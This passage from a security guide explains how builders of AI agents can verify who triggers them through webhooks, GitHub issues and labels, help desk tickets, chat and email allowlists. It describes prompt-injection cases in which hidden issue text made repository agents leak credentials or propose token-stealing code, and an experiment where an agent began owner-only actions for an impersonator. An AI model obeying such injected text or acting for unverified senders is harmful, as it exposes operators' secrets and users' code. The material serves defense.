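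Evidence of real attacks on these webhooks is thin. As of 24 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-61428* (2026) listed no reported exploitation of that flaw, no attack traffic at OffSeq's sensors and no exploit code in the main public collections. It estimated a 0.3% chance of exploitation within 30 days, but cautioned that this lack of evidence does not show the flaw is safe. For OpenClaw's tunnel option, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-29606* (2026) reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which found no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate it.

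But attackers do look for agent software. In May 2026 PraisonAI disclosed that an older API server, separate from its webhook adapters, shipped with authentication turned off. AuthorityGate's *PraisonAI Ships With Authentication Disabled by Default* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first automated probe for the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory appeared. The probe shows that somebody was searching for vulnerable servers, but not that they broke into one.

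A forged webhook is also easy to overlook afterwards, because it looks like an ordinary run in the agent's log. Anyone who operated an affected version on a public address should compare the agent's past runs with the sending service's delivery records. A run with no matching delivery suggests a forgery.

### Rules for builders

The program should refuse to start if any webhook lacks a secret. Logging a warning is not enough, as the Linear bot shows. The startup check should also reject blank or short secrets and any placeholder from the framework's sample configuration. If the program can reload its settings while running, it needs to repeat these checks on each request.

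Agent software should use the identifier in a request only to find the webhook's stored record, and should take the provider, signature scheme and secret from that record. With this design, AutoGPT would have had no second provider name to compare, and a sender couldn't choose a weaker scheme.

Debug switches that turn off verification should not exist in the production build. Even if a switch is off by default, copying a developer's configuration to the server can turn it on. Developers can test without one by signing their test events with a test secret, which also exercises the real check.

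The allowlist comes after verification, and the sender's name has to come from the verified body. In code, the order looks like this:

```python
def start(routes):
    for route in routes:
        if not strong_secret(route.secret):      # missing, short or placeholder
            raise SystemExit(f"{route.id}: set a webhook secret")

def receive(route_id, request):
    route = stored_routes.get(route_id)          # the ID only finds the record
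    if route is None:
        return "not found", 404
    if not route.verify(request):                # scheme and secret from the record
        return "bad signature", 401
    event = parse(request)
    if event.sender not in route.allowed:        # only now consult the list
        return "ignored", 200
    return queue_run(route, event)
```

Here `route.verify` stands for the signature, timestamp and replay checks. For email, the program would also require a DMARC pass before it checks the list. The program returns 200 for an unlisted sender so that the service doesn't retry.

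Builders who use a framework can review it by the same rules. They can remove the secret to see whether the program still starts, and read the code that chooses a verifier. If they can't upgrade an affected version immediately, they can put a small program in front of it that verifies signatures and forwards only genuine events, and block all other access to the framework's webhook address.

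## Checking the author of an issue, ticket or chat message

A webhook's signature protects the name of the account that caused the event from tampering, but the operator still has to decide whether that account may start the agent. On a public GitHub repository, anyone with a free account can cause an event, and help desks and chat services also pass on messages from outsiders.

Attackers already send hostile text through genuine events. Microsoft (2026) found injected instructions in public repositories that pass issues to AI agents from several vendors. One attacker hid them in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the model still receives. In another repository, every new issue started an agent that could search and read files and open pull requests. Someone filed what looked like a feature request, and the agent followed it step by step and proposed a documentation page with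 hidden code for stealing visitors' session tokens. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method there first.

### The account that acts and the accounts that write

Many repository agents run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A workflow file in the project lists the events that start a job. GitHub runs the job on a temporary virtual machine, which may hold API keys and a token for changing the repository.

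For each event, GitHub records an actor, the account whose action caused the event. The actor often differs from the people who wrote the text the agent reads.

| Event | Who can cause it on a public repository | Whose text the agent may read |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody opens an issue | Anyone with an account | The same person's |
| Somebody comments on an issue | Anyone with an account | The commenter's, the issue author's and earlier commenters' |
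| Somebody labels an issue | Collaborators with the triage role or higher | The issue author's and all commenters' |
| Somebody assigns an issue to an agent | Project members with the necessary rights | The issue author's and all commenters' |
| A scheduled time arrives | Nobody, though GitHub names a repository user as the actor | That of everyone whose issues the task reads |

GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator manage issues and labels but not change code.

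Checking who triggered the agent isn't enough when somebody else wrote the text it reads. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent by the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. An outsider's issue contained hidden instructions. A project member who was allowed to start the agent couldn't see them and assigned the issue to Copilot, which then exposed four credentials.

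### The default rule and the settings that relax it

Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude inside a repository's workflows, is a reasonable model for a default check. According to Anthropic, it makes two checks before Claude starts and stops the run if either fails. On issue and pull request events, the actor must have write access to the repository. On every event, the actor must be a human user, which prevents bots from triggering Claude in a loop.

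The operator can relax both rules. The setting `allowed_non_write_users` admits named users without write access, or everyone if its value is `"*"`. The setting `allowed_bots` admits bots. Scheduled runs skip the write-access check because no user authored the event.

Most other agents of this kind have no such default. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a survey by the cloud-security company Wiz, found that only Anthropic's action and OpenAI's Codex action check permissions themselves. Five others leave the check to whoever writes the workflow: GitHub's own `ai-inference`, Google's Gemini CLI action, Qodo's PR-Agent, CodeRabbit's reviewer, and a separate Anthropic action for security reviews. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use the Claude Code Action and more than 1,000 that use Google's.

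A missing author check matters most for events that outsiders can trigger and that give the job access to secrets. Wiz lists these events as new issues, issue comments, discussions and their comments, pull request review comments, and `pull_request_target`, a trigger that runs with the main repository's rights. An ordinary pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository starts a job without secrets.

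For comment triggers, Wiz recommends a condition that tests a field GitHub fills in:

```yaml
if: |
  contains(fromJSON('["OWNER","MEMBER","COLLABORATOR"]'),
    github.event.comment.author_association)
```

This keeps strangers out, but it is looser than Anthropic's rule. `MEMBER` covers everyone in the organization that owns the repository, and `COLLABORATOR` can include people with only the triage role. To admit only people with write access, a project should check the account's permission level through GitHub's API. The condition also checks only who wrote the comment, not who opened the issue.

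Many workflows also check whether the text mentions `@claude`. This avoids starting a virtual machine for every comment, but it doesn't restrict who can trigger the agent, since anyone can type the name.

### Trusting a name that ends in [bot]

A GitHub App is a program that acts on GitHub under its own account, whose name ends in `[bot]`. The write-access check in the Claude Code Action approved every actor with such a name, presumably because a repository's administrators normally install its apps. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that this was a mistake because anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open issues on any public repository, including those where the app isn't installed.

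When somebody started Claude by mentioning it, a second check used GitHub to confirm that the account belonged to a human, which blocked the outsider's app. Workflows that ran a fixed prompt on each event lacked this check, so the app could start them and supply the text even if every setting was correct.

RyotaK showed how an injected issue could make Claude reveal credentials from its environment, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the code. Anthropic's repository for the action used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that depends on it.

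RyotaK, of the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Four days later, Anthropic extended the human check to the unprotected workflows. Version 1.0.94 includes this fix and fixes for related problems. Anthropic rated the problems together at 7.8 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News, a security news site, found no public sign that anyone had used this path against a real target.

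In general, a check should use the account's identity rather than its name. A GitHub event includes the actor's account type and numeric ID, and neither depends on the name the owner chose.

Even an exact match on a name can fail. Wiz points out that if an operator lists a trusted app by name in `allowed_bots`, but that app was deleted or never registered, an attacker can register the name and inherit the trust. The same can happen with people, since a GitHub user who changes their username frees the old one for somebody else. A list of exceptions should therefore store numeric identifiers instead of names.

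An identity check can admit an outsider even when the identity is genuine. Many projects let Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating software dependencies, start their agent, and users can give Dependabot commands in comments. Wiz describes how an outsider can use such a command to make Dependabot the actor on a pull request that the outsider controls. In Wiz's test, the workflow rejected the outsider's own attempt, then accepted the one that Dependabot appeared to have made.

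Before admitting a bot, the operator should therefore find out who can make it act and whose text it passes on. After Wiz's report, OpenAI removed Dependabot from its action's list of trusted accounts and added a setting for admitting individual bots. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that a bot on the `allowed_bots` list doesn't need write access.

### Letting anyone start the agent

Cline is an open-source programming assistant. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow that used the Claude Code Action to sort new issues. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) explains that the workflow set `allowed_non_write_users` to `"*"` and let Claude run shell commands. The workflow also put each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write an issue title that might make Claude run a command on Cline's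 virtual machine.

The issue workflow's token could only read the code and edit issues, but an attacker who controlled the workflow could still reach the credentials for publishing Cline. GitHub lets workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache of stored files, and Cline's nightly release job, which held those credentials, loaded software from that cache. The attacker could replace the cached files and wait for the release job to run them.

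The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, according to *Clinejection*, the article he published on 9 February after getting no answer. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. The altered version was available for about eight hours. Rizwan reports that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release and contained no malicious code.

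The evidence that an injected issue title led to the theft of the token is strong but circumstantial, although The Hacker News presents the link as established. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by his own public tool for this kind of attack. He calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done but doesn't identify a particular issue.

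Cline removed its AI workflows for sorting issues instead of trying to repair them, and decided that future automation would be read-only, with no shell access. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with short-lived ones that npm issues to a specific workflow.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues contained the same wildcard, so RyotaK expects that many projects inherited it. Anthropic's security documentation warned that the setting was risky. In August 2026, SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reported that Novee Security had found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. sisaku's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* documents a free check that finds the wildcard in workflow files. The check flags only `"*"`, so a long list of names passes.

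Wildcards are hard to avoid when an agent's job is to sort issues that strangers submit. Anthropic's documentation suggested limiting such a workflow to a token that can only edit issues. RyotaK objects that this token can still change or delete other people's issues, and that the job also holds the key for Anthropic's API. He obtained the token through a summary of Claude's work that the action published by default. Anthropic has since turned the summary off.

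Microsoft later found another leak, in a test workflow that let users without write access start Claude. In that mode the action automatically hid secrets from shell commands, but Claude's file-reading tool could still access them. Anthropic blocked this in Claude Code 2.1.128, released in May 2026, six days after Microsoft's report. Since researchers keep finding such gaps, anyone building a public issue sorter should assume that a stranger can take full control of the agent. The agent can read the issue and return one label from a fixed list, while a separate program that holds the token applies the label. An agent that changes code should start only for people with write access.

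### Approving one event and reading another

RyotaK also found a way to attack through a trusted user's issue. Suppose a maintainer opens an issue and asks Claude to work on it. An attacker with a token that can edit issues changes the text after the workflow starts but before Claude reads it. The permission check passes because the maintainer started the run. In response, Anthropic made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

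GitHub's Copilot agent had the same weakness a year earlier, and the attacker didn't need a token to exploit it. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes how an outsider could open a harmless issue, wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and immediately replace the text with instructions for the agent. The outsider could then restore the original text and delete the revision, so the maintainer would never see the instructions. GitHub fixed this in July 2025.

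A cutoff time prevents these changes only if it belongs to the event that the maintainer approved. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, published by the security company CodeAnt AI, found that version 1.0.185 of the Claude Code Action could take it from a different event. When somebody started Claude by applying a label, the action checked the write access of the person named in the event. To find the time of the trigger, it then searched the issue's history for the newest event that applied the same label, no matter who had caused it. Jha's test went like this:

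```
10:01  A maintainer applies the label. The action checks and approves the maintainer.
10:02  A collaborator with the triage role posts a comment.
10:03  The same collaborator removes the label and applies it again.
       The maintainer's run looks up the newest label event and finds 10:03.
       It includes the comment from 10:02.
```

The action would have rejected the collaborator if they had tried to start Claude directly, but they could still reapply the label to add text to a run that could edit, commit and push code.

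The attack needs a workflow that starts on labels, a hostile collaborator with the triage role, and good timing. Jha's test also made the attack easier, because the maintainer's task told the agent to copy a value from the comments into a file. The test used the action's real code with simulated GitHub responses, synthetic credentials and a local stand-in for the model. It showed that the late comment reached the prompt and that the run could write to a repository, but it did not measure how often a real model would act on such a comment.

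Anthropic confirmed the flaw on 13 August 2026 and rated it 7.5. As of 24 August, Jha could not confirm a fixed version. Until Anthropic confirms one, operators can restrict who may apply the label and have a person review the output of label-triggered runs. Jha recommends that the action use an identifier for the original event, or at least require the same actor and ignore any event later than the delivery. If several events could match, the run should stop.

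The finding also contradicts common advice about labels. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends starting jobs with labels. According to the cheat sheet, only accounts with write access can apply labels, so no further check is necessary. But people with the triage role can also apply labels, so a builder who follows this advice would let people without write access start the agent. The program should check the permission of whoever applied the label.

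OWASP gives sounder advice on pull requests, which is that a maintainer who approves a test run should name the exact commit, and the job should fetch only that commit. GitHub's help pages for CodeQL, its code scanner, include an example of a vulnerable job that requires the label "safe to test" but fetches the branch by name. An attacker can therefore change the code after a maintainer has reviewed it and applied the label.

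For issues, the equivalent is to take the title and body from the signed event instead of fetching them again. The program can still ask GitHub whether the issue is open, which stops the replays described earlier, as long as it doesn't replace the text with a newer version. For a repository agent that starts on a label, the check could look like this:

```python
def on_label(event, received_at):
    actor = event["sender"]
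    if actor["type"] != "User":                       # GitHub sets the type
        return "ignored"
    level = github.permission(REPO, actor["login"])   # ask GitHub, don't guess
    if event["label"]["name"] != TRIGGER or level not in ("admin", "write"):
        return "ignored"
    issue = event["issue"]                            # text from the signed event
    comments = [c for c in github.comments(REPO, issue["number"])
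                if c.updated_at < received_at]        # nothing added or edited later
    return queue_run(issue["title"], issue["body"], comments)
```

The program runs only after the signature check and records `received_at` as soon as the request arrives. A comment posted between the labeling and the delivery still gets in. This gap grows if GitHub delivers the event late, and it is then safer to ask the maintainer to apply the label again.

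The cutoff lets the maintainer read everything before approving it, but it doesn't help with text the maintainer can't see, such as the HTML comments Microsoft found. The Claude Code Action removes HTML comments and invisible characters, and other agents should do the same. GitHub can also filter what an agent reads by the author's role, which a later section discusses.

### Tickets in a help desk

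A help desk turns requests from email, web forms, customer portals and phone calls into tickets, and can then send a signed webhook that starts the support agent. The webhook may look the same for every channel, but the evidence of the customer's identity varies greatly between them.

| How the request arrived | What the help desk knows about the author |
|---|---|
| Customer portal with a login | Which account submitted it |
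| Email | The address in the From line, which may be forged |
| Public form or chat window without a login | Whatever name and address the visitor typed |
| Phone call that an employee wrote down | Which employee created the ticket, but not who called |

When a ticket comes from an email, the help desk normally copies the From address into the customer field. A forged message that would fail DMARC can therefore become a ticket under a real customer's name, and the help desk will sign the webhook it sends about that ticket. A builder who checks only the webhook's signature and the customer field loses the protection of DMARC.

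Some help desks, including Zendesk, can add people in the Cc line of an email to the ticket and send them copies of the replies. A stranger could forge a customer's address as the sender, put their own address in the Cc line, and receive any account details in the support agent's reply. The agent should therefore send replies that contain account details only to the customer.

The program needs the DMARC result of the original email. If the help desk provides it, or lets the program fetch the message with its headers, the program can apply the same rules as for mail that arrives directly. Otherwise, the company can have its own program receive the mail first, check it, and create the ticket through the help desk's API, with the result in a field that customers can't edit. If neither is possible, the agent should treat every ticket from email as a request from an unknown person. It can answer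 general questions and ask the customer to log in to the portal for anything else.

When a later comment triggers a run, the program should check who wrote it and through which channel, instead of relying on the customer named on the ticket. Help desks attach email replies to an existing ticket, often using a reference in the subject line or reply address, so someone other than the original customer may be able to add to it.

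The author's identity is also easily lost when one platform passes work to another. When Jira starts a repository agent, GitHub attributes the run to the account that owns Jira's token. That account must have write access, so a check on the actor will always pass, even if a stranger filed the ticket. The connection should pass on the ticket author's Jira account, and the program should check that account against Jira's own records before using the token.

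### Messages in a chat channel

Chat services can identify a sender more reliably than email can, because people have to log in. A Slack event includes an identifier for the user who posted the message. The program should compare this identifier with its list and ignore the display name, which many users can change themselves. If the payment-approval agent took requests in a Slack channel and matched names, a user in the channel could impersonate Dana Ruiz by changing their display name.

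Not everyone in a company's chat is an employee. Slack and Microsoft Teams both let companies invite guests, such as contractors or auditors, and share channels with other organizations. In a shared channel, the other organization manages its own users' accounts. If someone takes over one of those accounts, the agent's operator may never hear about it. The program should therefore check who the user is, which organization the account belongs to, and whether it is a guest account.

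This matters especially for agents that respond to every message in a channel, which OpenAI's workspace agents can do. The channel's membership then serves as the agent's allowlist. An employee who adds a guest to discuss a project also lets the guest start the agent, probably without realizing it. Operators should give such an agent its own channel with a fixed membership, or have the program check the author of each message.

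In Copilot Studio, triggers use the builder's credentials, so a guest's message could make the agent open files that the guest can't. Where the platform allows it, the agent should look things up with the permissions of the person who asked. Otherwise, the program should let only people with the same access as the builder start the agent.

Automated messages cause the same problem as Dependabot. A monitoring tool or web form may post to the channel under its own bot account, but the message can contain text that an outsider wrote, such as an error message or a customer's comment. The agent should ignore messages from bots unless it has to respond to one of these tools. In that case, the operator should treat the text as coming from whoever can write to the tool.

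Many chat agents also read the surrounding conversation when somebody mentions them. An employee may ask the agent to deal with a thread written mostly by a guest, who can often edit those messages afterwards. The program should save the thread when the mention arrives, along with the identifier and organization of each message's author, and give the agent that copy. For a payment, the program should take the invoice number and amount only from the authorized employee's own message.

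## Writing the list of permitted senders

The checks described so far give the program a reliable domain, address or account number to compare. The operator still has to decide which of these may start the agent, and for which tasks. That depends mostly on whether the people who need the agent are a closed group, a known group whose members change, or the public.

### Who needs to start the agent

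The payment-approval agent accepts requests only from a closed group, so its list holds five addresses. When Dana goes on holiday, her stand-in can't release an invoice until somebody adds their address to the list. Suppliers also have to send their invoices to a person instead of to the agent. The company should accept these delays, because a late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one.

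The repository agent serves a group that changes as people join and leave the project. Its operator doesn't need a separate list, because GitHub records who has write access and the program can check that record at each event. But outsiders' bug reports wait until a maintainer starts the agent, which may take days on a project run by volunteers. If that is too slow, the project can add the label-only sorter described earlier.

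Some agents write to outsiders first. AgentMail's *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* gives the example of an agent that makes restaurant reservations, and suggests accepting new mail only from the company's own domain but replies from anyone.

The support agent has to serve the public. If it answered only customers on file, the company would lose enquiries from prospective customers, and existing customers writing from a new address would get no reply. Its list therefore sets only what the agent may do for each sender.

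Some products offer a blocklist as an alternative to an allowlist. Receiptor AI, a service that collects receipts from email, lets users scan mail from listed senders only or from everyone except blocked ones (*How to manage allowed and blocked senders*). A blocklist reduces nuisance mail, but an attacker can get past it by opening a new account.

Companies can also close an assistant to all outside mail. A Microsoft rule, now in preview, stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from using email from outside a company's own domains in its answers. The rule restricts what Copilot reads, not what triggers it, but it shows the drawbacks of a closed policy. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) notes that Copilot loses useful information from trusted partners, and that even sister companies count as external if they have their own Microsoft 365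 accounts. The article suggests limiting the rule to likely targets, such as executives.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a sender allowlist reduces successful attacks on agents, so these choices rest on reasoning about who can send what. The closest result comes from the attack tests in *ClawSafety* (2026), where requests to send out data succeeded most often when they came from a team lead or direct manager.

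### What each entry should match

For email, once a message passes DMARC, the program should compare the full From address with the list. For a chat service or code host, it should use the platform's permanent account identifier. Each outside system, such as a monitoring tool, should get its own webhook endpoint and secret, so that the operator can cut it off without affecting the others.

Developers often match senders by name anyway, although users can change their names. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, examined 35 security advisories about the code that connects OpenClaw to messaging services. In 13 of them, the allowlist checked a name that users can edit. For example, if an operator permitted the account `alice` on the chat service Nextcloud Talk, any other user could get in by changing their display name to "alice". The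 Telegram code had a similar flaw, which the project's tests didn't reveal because one of them treated matching by username as a feature. More advisories on the same mistake appeared after the study, for Discord in June (OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026)) and for Slack in July (GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026)).

The program also has to compare the whole identifier. Matrix, a chat network, consists of many independent servers, so two people can have the same username on different servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes how OpenClaw ignored the server when comparing usernames, which let in strangers with a matching username on another server. Email checks have the same flaw if they match only part of the domain. A test for whether the domain contains `example.com` also accepts `example.com.attacker.net`, and a test for whether it ends in `example.com` accepts `notexample.com`.

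Matching an unauthenticated From address is just as unsafe, because attackers can often guess which addresses are on a list. According to Microsoft's *How to securely add a sender to an allow list in Office 365*, executives commonly list each other as safe senders, and phishers exploit this. Sophos, a security company, recommends enforcing authentication on every permitted address in its mail filter, because forged mail could otherwise skip the filter's scans. Matching Reply-To is no safer, because a stranger can send mail from their own domain, pass DMARC for it, and put Dana's address in Reply-To.

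The program should compare the sender's user ID with the list before the model runs, which is safer than leaving the comparison to the model. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed this in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the researcher's user ID hadn't changed. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent no longer had that history and began preparing actions reserved for its owner. The paper suggests putting the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions, but that would still leave the comparison to the model.

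### Addresses and whole domains

An entry for one address admits whoever can send as that address, while an entry for a whole domain admits everyone with a mailbox there, including interns, contractors and perhaps a scanner that sends email. Domain entries are easier to maintain because nobody has to update them when a supplier's staff change, but they suit only requests that any employee of the supplier might reasonably make.

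Listing a free-mail domain such as gmail.com admits everyone, because anyone can open an account there in a few minutes and send mail that passes DMARC. An operator can still list one customer's Gmail address. Microsoft's *Create safe sender lists in EOP*, a guide to its mail filter, advises against entries for popular domains and against relying on the sender's domain without also requiring `dmarc=pass`. The same problem arises when a service, such as an invoicing or e-signature company, sends mail for its customers from its own domain, because an entry for that domain admits all of those customers.

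Since DMARC verifies only the domain, an entry for Dana's address also relies on example.com to control who can send as her. The operator can ask the company's mail administrator how its own domain controls this, but usually can't find out for a supplier's domain, which is a reason to give outside addresses fewer rights than internal ones.

The list can record these rights, along with who is responsible for each entry and when it expires:

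```python
ENTRIES = [
    {"address": "dana@example.com", "may": "release_payment",
     "owner": "finance", "until": date(2027, 1, 31)},
    {"domain": "supplier.example", "may": "ask_invoice_status",
     "owner": "purchasing", "until": date(2026, 12, 31)},
]

def rights(sender):                        # From address, after a DMARC pass
    address = sender.strip().lower()
    domain = address.rsplit("@", 1)[-1]
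    return {e["may"] for e in ENTRIES
            if date.today() <= e["until"]
            and (e.get("address") == address or e.get("domain") == domain)}
```

If nothing matches, the function returns an empty set and the agent doesn't start. An empty list therefore admits nobody.

### Mail from unlisted senders

The operator has four main ways to treat a message from somebody who isn't on the list.

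| Treatment | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject at the mail server | The text never reaches the agent, and an honest sender gets an error | New business may go elsewhere; a stranger can test which addresses the server accepts |
| Store without processing | Someone can recover the message later | The sender thinks it arrived, but perhaps nobody looks |
| Hold for a person | Honest newcomers get through | Staff time, and reviewers who stop reading |
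| Process without tools | The sender gets a quick answer | Hostile text still reaches the model and can distort its answer |

The payment-approval agent should reject mail from unlisted senders, since its five permitted senders can call the finance department if something goes wrong. The support agent should process unlisted mail without tools and answer only general questions. It also needs a limit on replies per address, because otherwise it and another automatic responder could reply to each other indefinitely.

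If the operator stores blocked messages, the agent must not be able to find them later. AgentMail leaves them out of its listings unless the request uses a key with a specific permission, so the agent's key should not have that permission.

Holding unlisted messages for review works only while the queue is short. Suppose a company receives 30 unlisted messages a day and one hostile message a month. In a month of 20 working days, a reviewer sees about 600 harmless messages for each hostile one, and will probably be approving messages without reading them by the time the hostile one arrives. Zoho warns that people bypass or rubber-stamp approvals if they have to open a separate system and piece together the context. It recommends showing the proposed action, its background and the reason for the review in one place.

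OpenClaw keeps its queue short by asking the owner to approve each person once instead of approving every message. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, an unknown sender receives a pairing code by default, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. Codes expire after an hour. Each channel can have at most three pending requests, so a stranger might be able to fill all three places and keep an honest newcomer out. The owner should confirm through another channel who sent the code.

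### How products apply sender rules

Nylas, which provides mailboxes for agents, lets builders write rules that match the sender and then block a message or move it to a folder. A rule can test whether a sender is on a list, but not whether the sender is missing from it. Muhammad's *Blocking Prompt Injection Before It Reaches Your LLM* works around this with a single rule that blocks a message if the sender's domain is not the first permitted domain, not the second, and so on. A rule can hold up to 50 conditions, and the builder can't continue the list in a second rule because each rule would block the senders that the other permits. For a longer list, the builder can move mail from listed senders into a folder and let the agent read only that folder.

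According to its documentation, Nylas blocks a message if a temporary fault prevents it from evaluating a blocking rule. It also returns a temporary error, so the sending server tries again later. The rule therefore fails closed, and legitimate mail should arrive late instead of getting lost. But an account with no rules accepts mail from everyone, and a new rule has no effect until the builder attaches it to a workspace (a group of accounts).

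Muhammad argues that such an allowlist makes injection from unknown senders impossible. That is true only if strangers can't forge a listed domain, and the rules, as Nylas describes them, don't require the sender's domain to pass DMARC. Nylas also rejects some mail at a point in the SMTP exchange when a server normally knows only the envelope sender, and Dana's envelope sender differs from her From address. A builder should therefore test the rule with a forged message from a listed domain and with a genuine message whose envelope sender differs from its From address.

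AgentMail's allowlist takes effect when the builder adds the first entry. AgentMail then labels mail from senders not on the list "blocked", stores it and sends a different event, so an agent that listens only for the normal event doesn't start. Deleting the last entry presumably opens the inbox to everyone again, so when replacing the only entry, it's safer to add the new one before deleting the old one.

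AgentMail checks replies against a separate list instead of this one, and an empty reply list admits everyone. It treats a message as a reply if the In-Reply-To header contains the identifier of a message the agent sent. The sender writes that header, so anyone who learns one of those identifiers can probably get around the main list. For the payment-approval agent, the builder should enter the same five addresses in both lists.

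According to AgentMail's *Lists*, a list can apply to a whole organization, a group of inboxes or one inbox, and the narrowest match decides. If a supplier's mail is compromised and an administrator blocks its domain for the whole organization, an inbox that permits the domain will still accept its mail. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenClaw, whose lists apply at several levels with complicated rules of precedence. Users may misread the result, and an audit can miss the error because the policy is valid but isn't what the user meant.

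AgentMail now documents looser authentication rules than the ones described earlier. It drops mail that fails DMARC under a policy of `quarantine` or `reject`, but no longer drops mail just because SPF or DKIM failed. Forged mail that passes SPF for an unrelated domain can still get through, at least if the forged domain has no DMARC record, and could then match the allowlist and start the agent. Since 9 September 2026, AgentMail has provided an `authentication_results` field, which gives each result and the domain it applies to. The program should check this field before it consults its own list.

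Telnyx, a communications company, accepts up to 500 addresses or domains on each allowlist or blocklist. Telnyx's *List sender filters for an inbox* states that a blocklist match overrides an allowlist match, so a builder can block a compromised supplier that is still on the allowlist. If both lists are empty, Telnyx accepts every sender. Similarly, an empty channel allowlist in OpenClaw lets everyone in the channel use its slash commands. Neither Telnyx's page nor AgentMail's explains what happens if the service can't read its lists, so a builder should ask the provider and repeat the check in the program that receives the event.

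If a list gives people different rights, their conversations also need to be separate. OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session by default, so text from someone who may only ask questions can still be in the model's context when a person with more rights gives an order. OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each sender if several people can write to the agent.

### Keeping the list current

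When a colleague leaves, their company normally closes the mailbox but may later give the address to a new employee with the same name, so the operator should remove the entry on the day the person leaves. Outside contacts are harder to keep up to date, because a supplier rarely announces that an accounts clerk has left. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that Telegram usernames, like GitHub's, can also pass to a stranger, who then inherits the permission.

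OpenClaw added a repair tool that replaces Telegram usernames in old allowlists with numeric identifiers. The tool can only look up a username's current holder. If a stranger has since taken the username, the tool will make the stranger's access permanent, so the operator should confirm each identifier with the intended sender.

If a domain on the list expires, whoever registers it next controls its DNS and can publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records, after which their mail passes every check. Operators should remove entries for suppliers that have closed or changed their name, and check the registration dates of the remaining domains.

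A request to add a supplier, or to change an existing one's address, may be fraudulent, so somebody should confirm it by calling a number already on file. The agent must not be able to edit its own list, because an injected instruction could then add the attacker. AgentMail manages lists through its API, so the agent should have an API key that can't edit them.

People also add exceptions when missing mail holds up their work. Microsoft's mail filter can automatically remove an allow entry 45 days after the entry was last used, and it alerts the administrator. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, an administrator complains that mail from the e-signature service DocuSign stops arriving every 45 days and asks how to make the entry permanent. But a permanent entry for `docusign.net` on an agent's list could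 let anyone with a DocuSign account start the agent.

The expiry date in the example list helps only if the program warns the entry's owner a week or two beforehand. Otherwise Dana's requests will suddenly stop working, and someone will probably permit all of example.com to fix it. The program should also record which entry admitted each run, so that the owner can find and delete entries nobody has used for months.

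## What passes every check

The checks so far establish which domain or account a message came from and whether the operator permits that source. An attacker can satisfy them without breaking any by writing from a domain they own, taking over an account the operator trusts, or getting a trusted person or service to pass on their text. According to RFC 9989, even a correct DMARC pass doesn't mean a message can be trusted.

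The table compares five such routes against DMARC and against a list of exact addresses like the payment-approval agent's.

| Route | DMARC result | Gets past a list of exact addresses? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own domain | Pass for that domain | No |
| A domain that resembles a trusted one | Pass for the lookalike | No, unless somebody adds it by mistake |
| A permitted sender's hijacked account | Pass | Yes |
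| A permitted sender passes on somebody else's text | Pass | Yes |
| A trusted service's notification contains an outsider's text | Pass for the service | Yes, if the service is on the list |

The support agent accepts mail from the public, so all five routes reach it.

### Mail from an attacker's own domain

Anyone can register a domain, publish SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it and send mail that passes all three checks. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the industry association APWG, indicates that fraudsters routinely buy domains. It includes an analysis by the security company Fortra of thousands of attempts at business email compromise, in which somebody poses by email as a colleague or supplier to get money or information. The fraudsters registered their domains with ordinary registrars, most often Namecheap (16%), NameSilo (12%) and Dynadot (11%).

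APWG doesn't report how many of these domains had working authentication. The best-known figure is from 2024, when Darktrace, another security company, reported that 62% of the 17.8 million phishing emails it had detected passed DMARC. An agent that required a pass would have let about 11 million of them through to its next check. The share among all phishing sent may have been lower, because mail servers had probably refused some forged messages before Darktrace could count them. But the figure predates Microsoft's 2025 sender rules, which gave all bulk senders, including dishonest ones, another reason to authenticate.

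A pass rate like this one also combines mail from the attackers' own domains, free mail accounts and hijacked accounts. Of these, only the hijacked accounts would match an entry on a careful allowlist.

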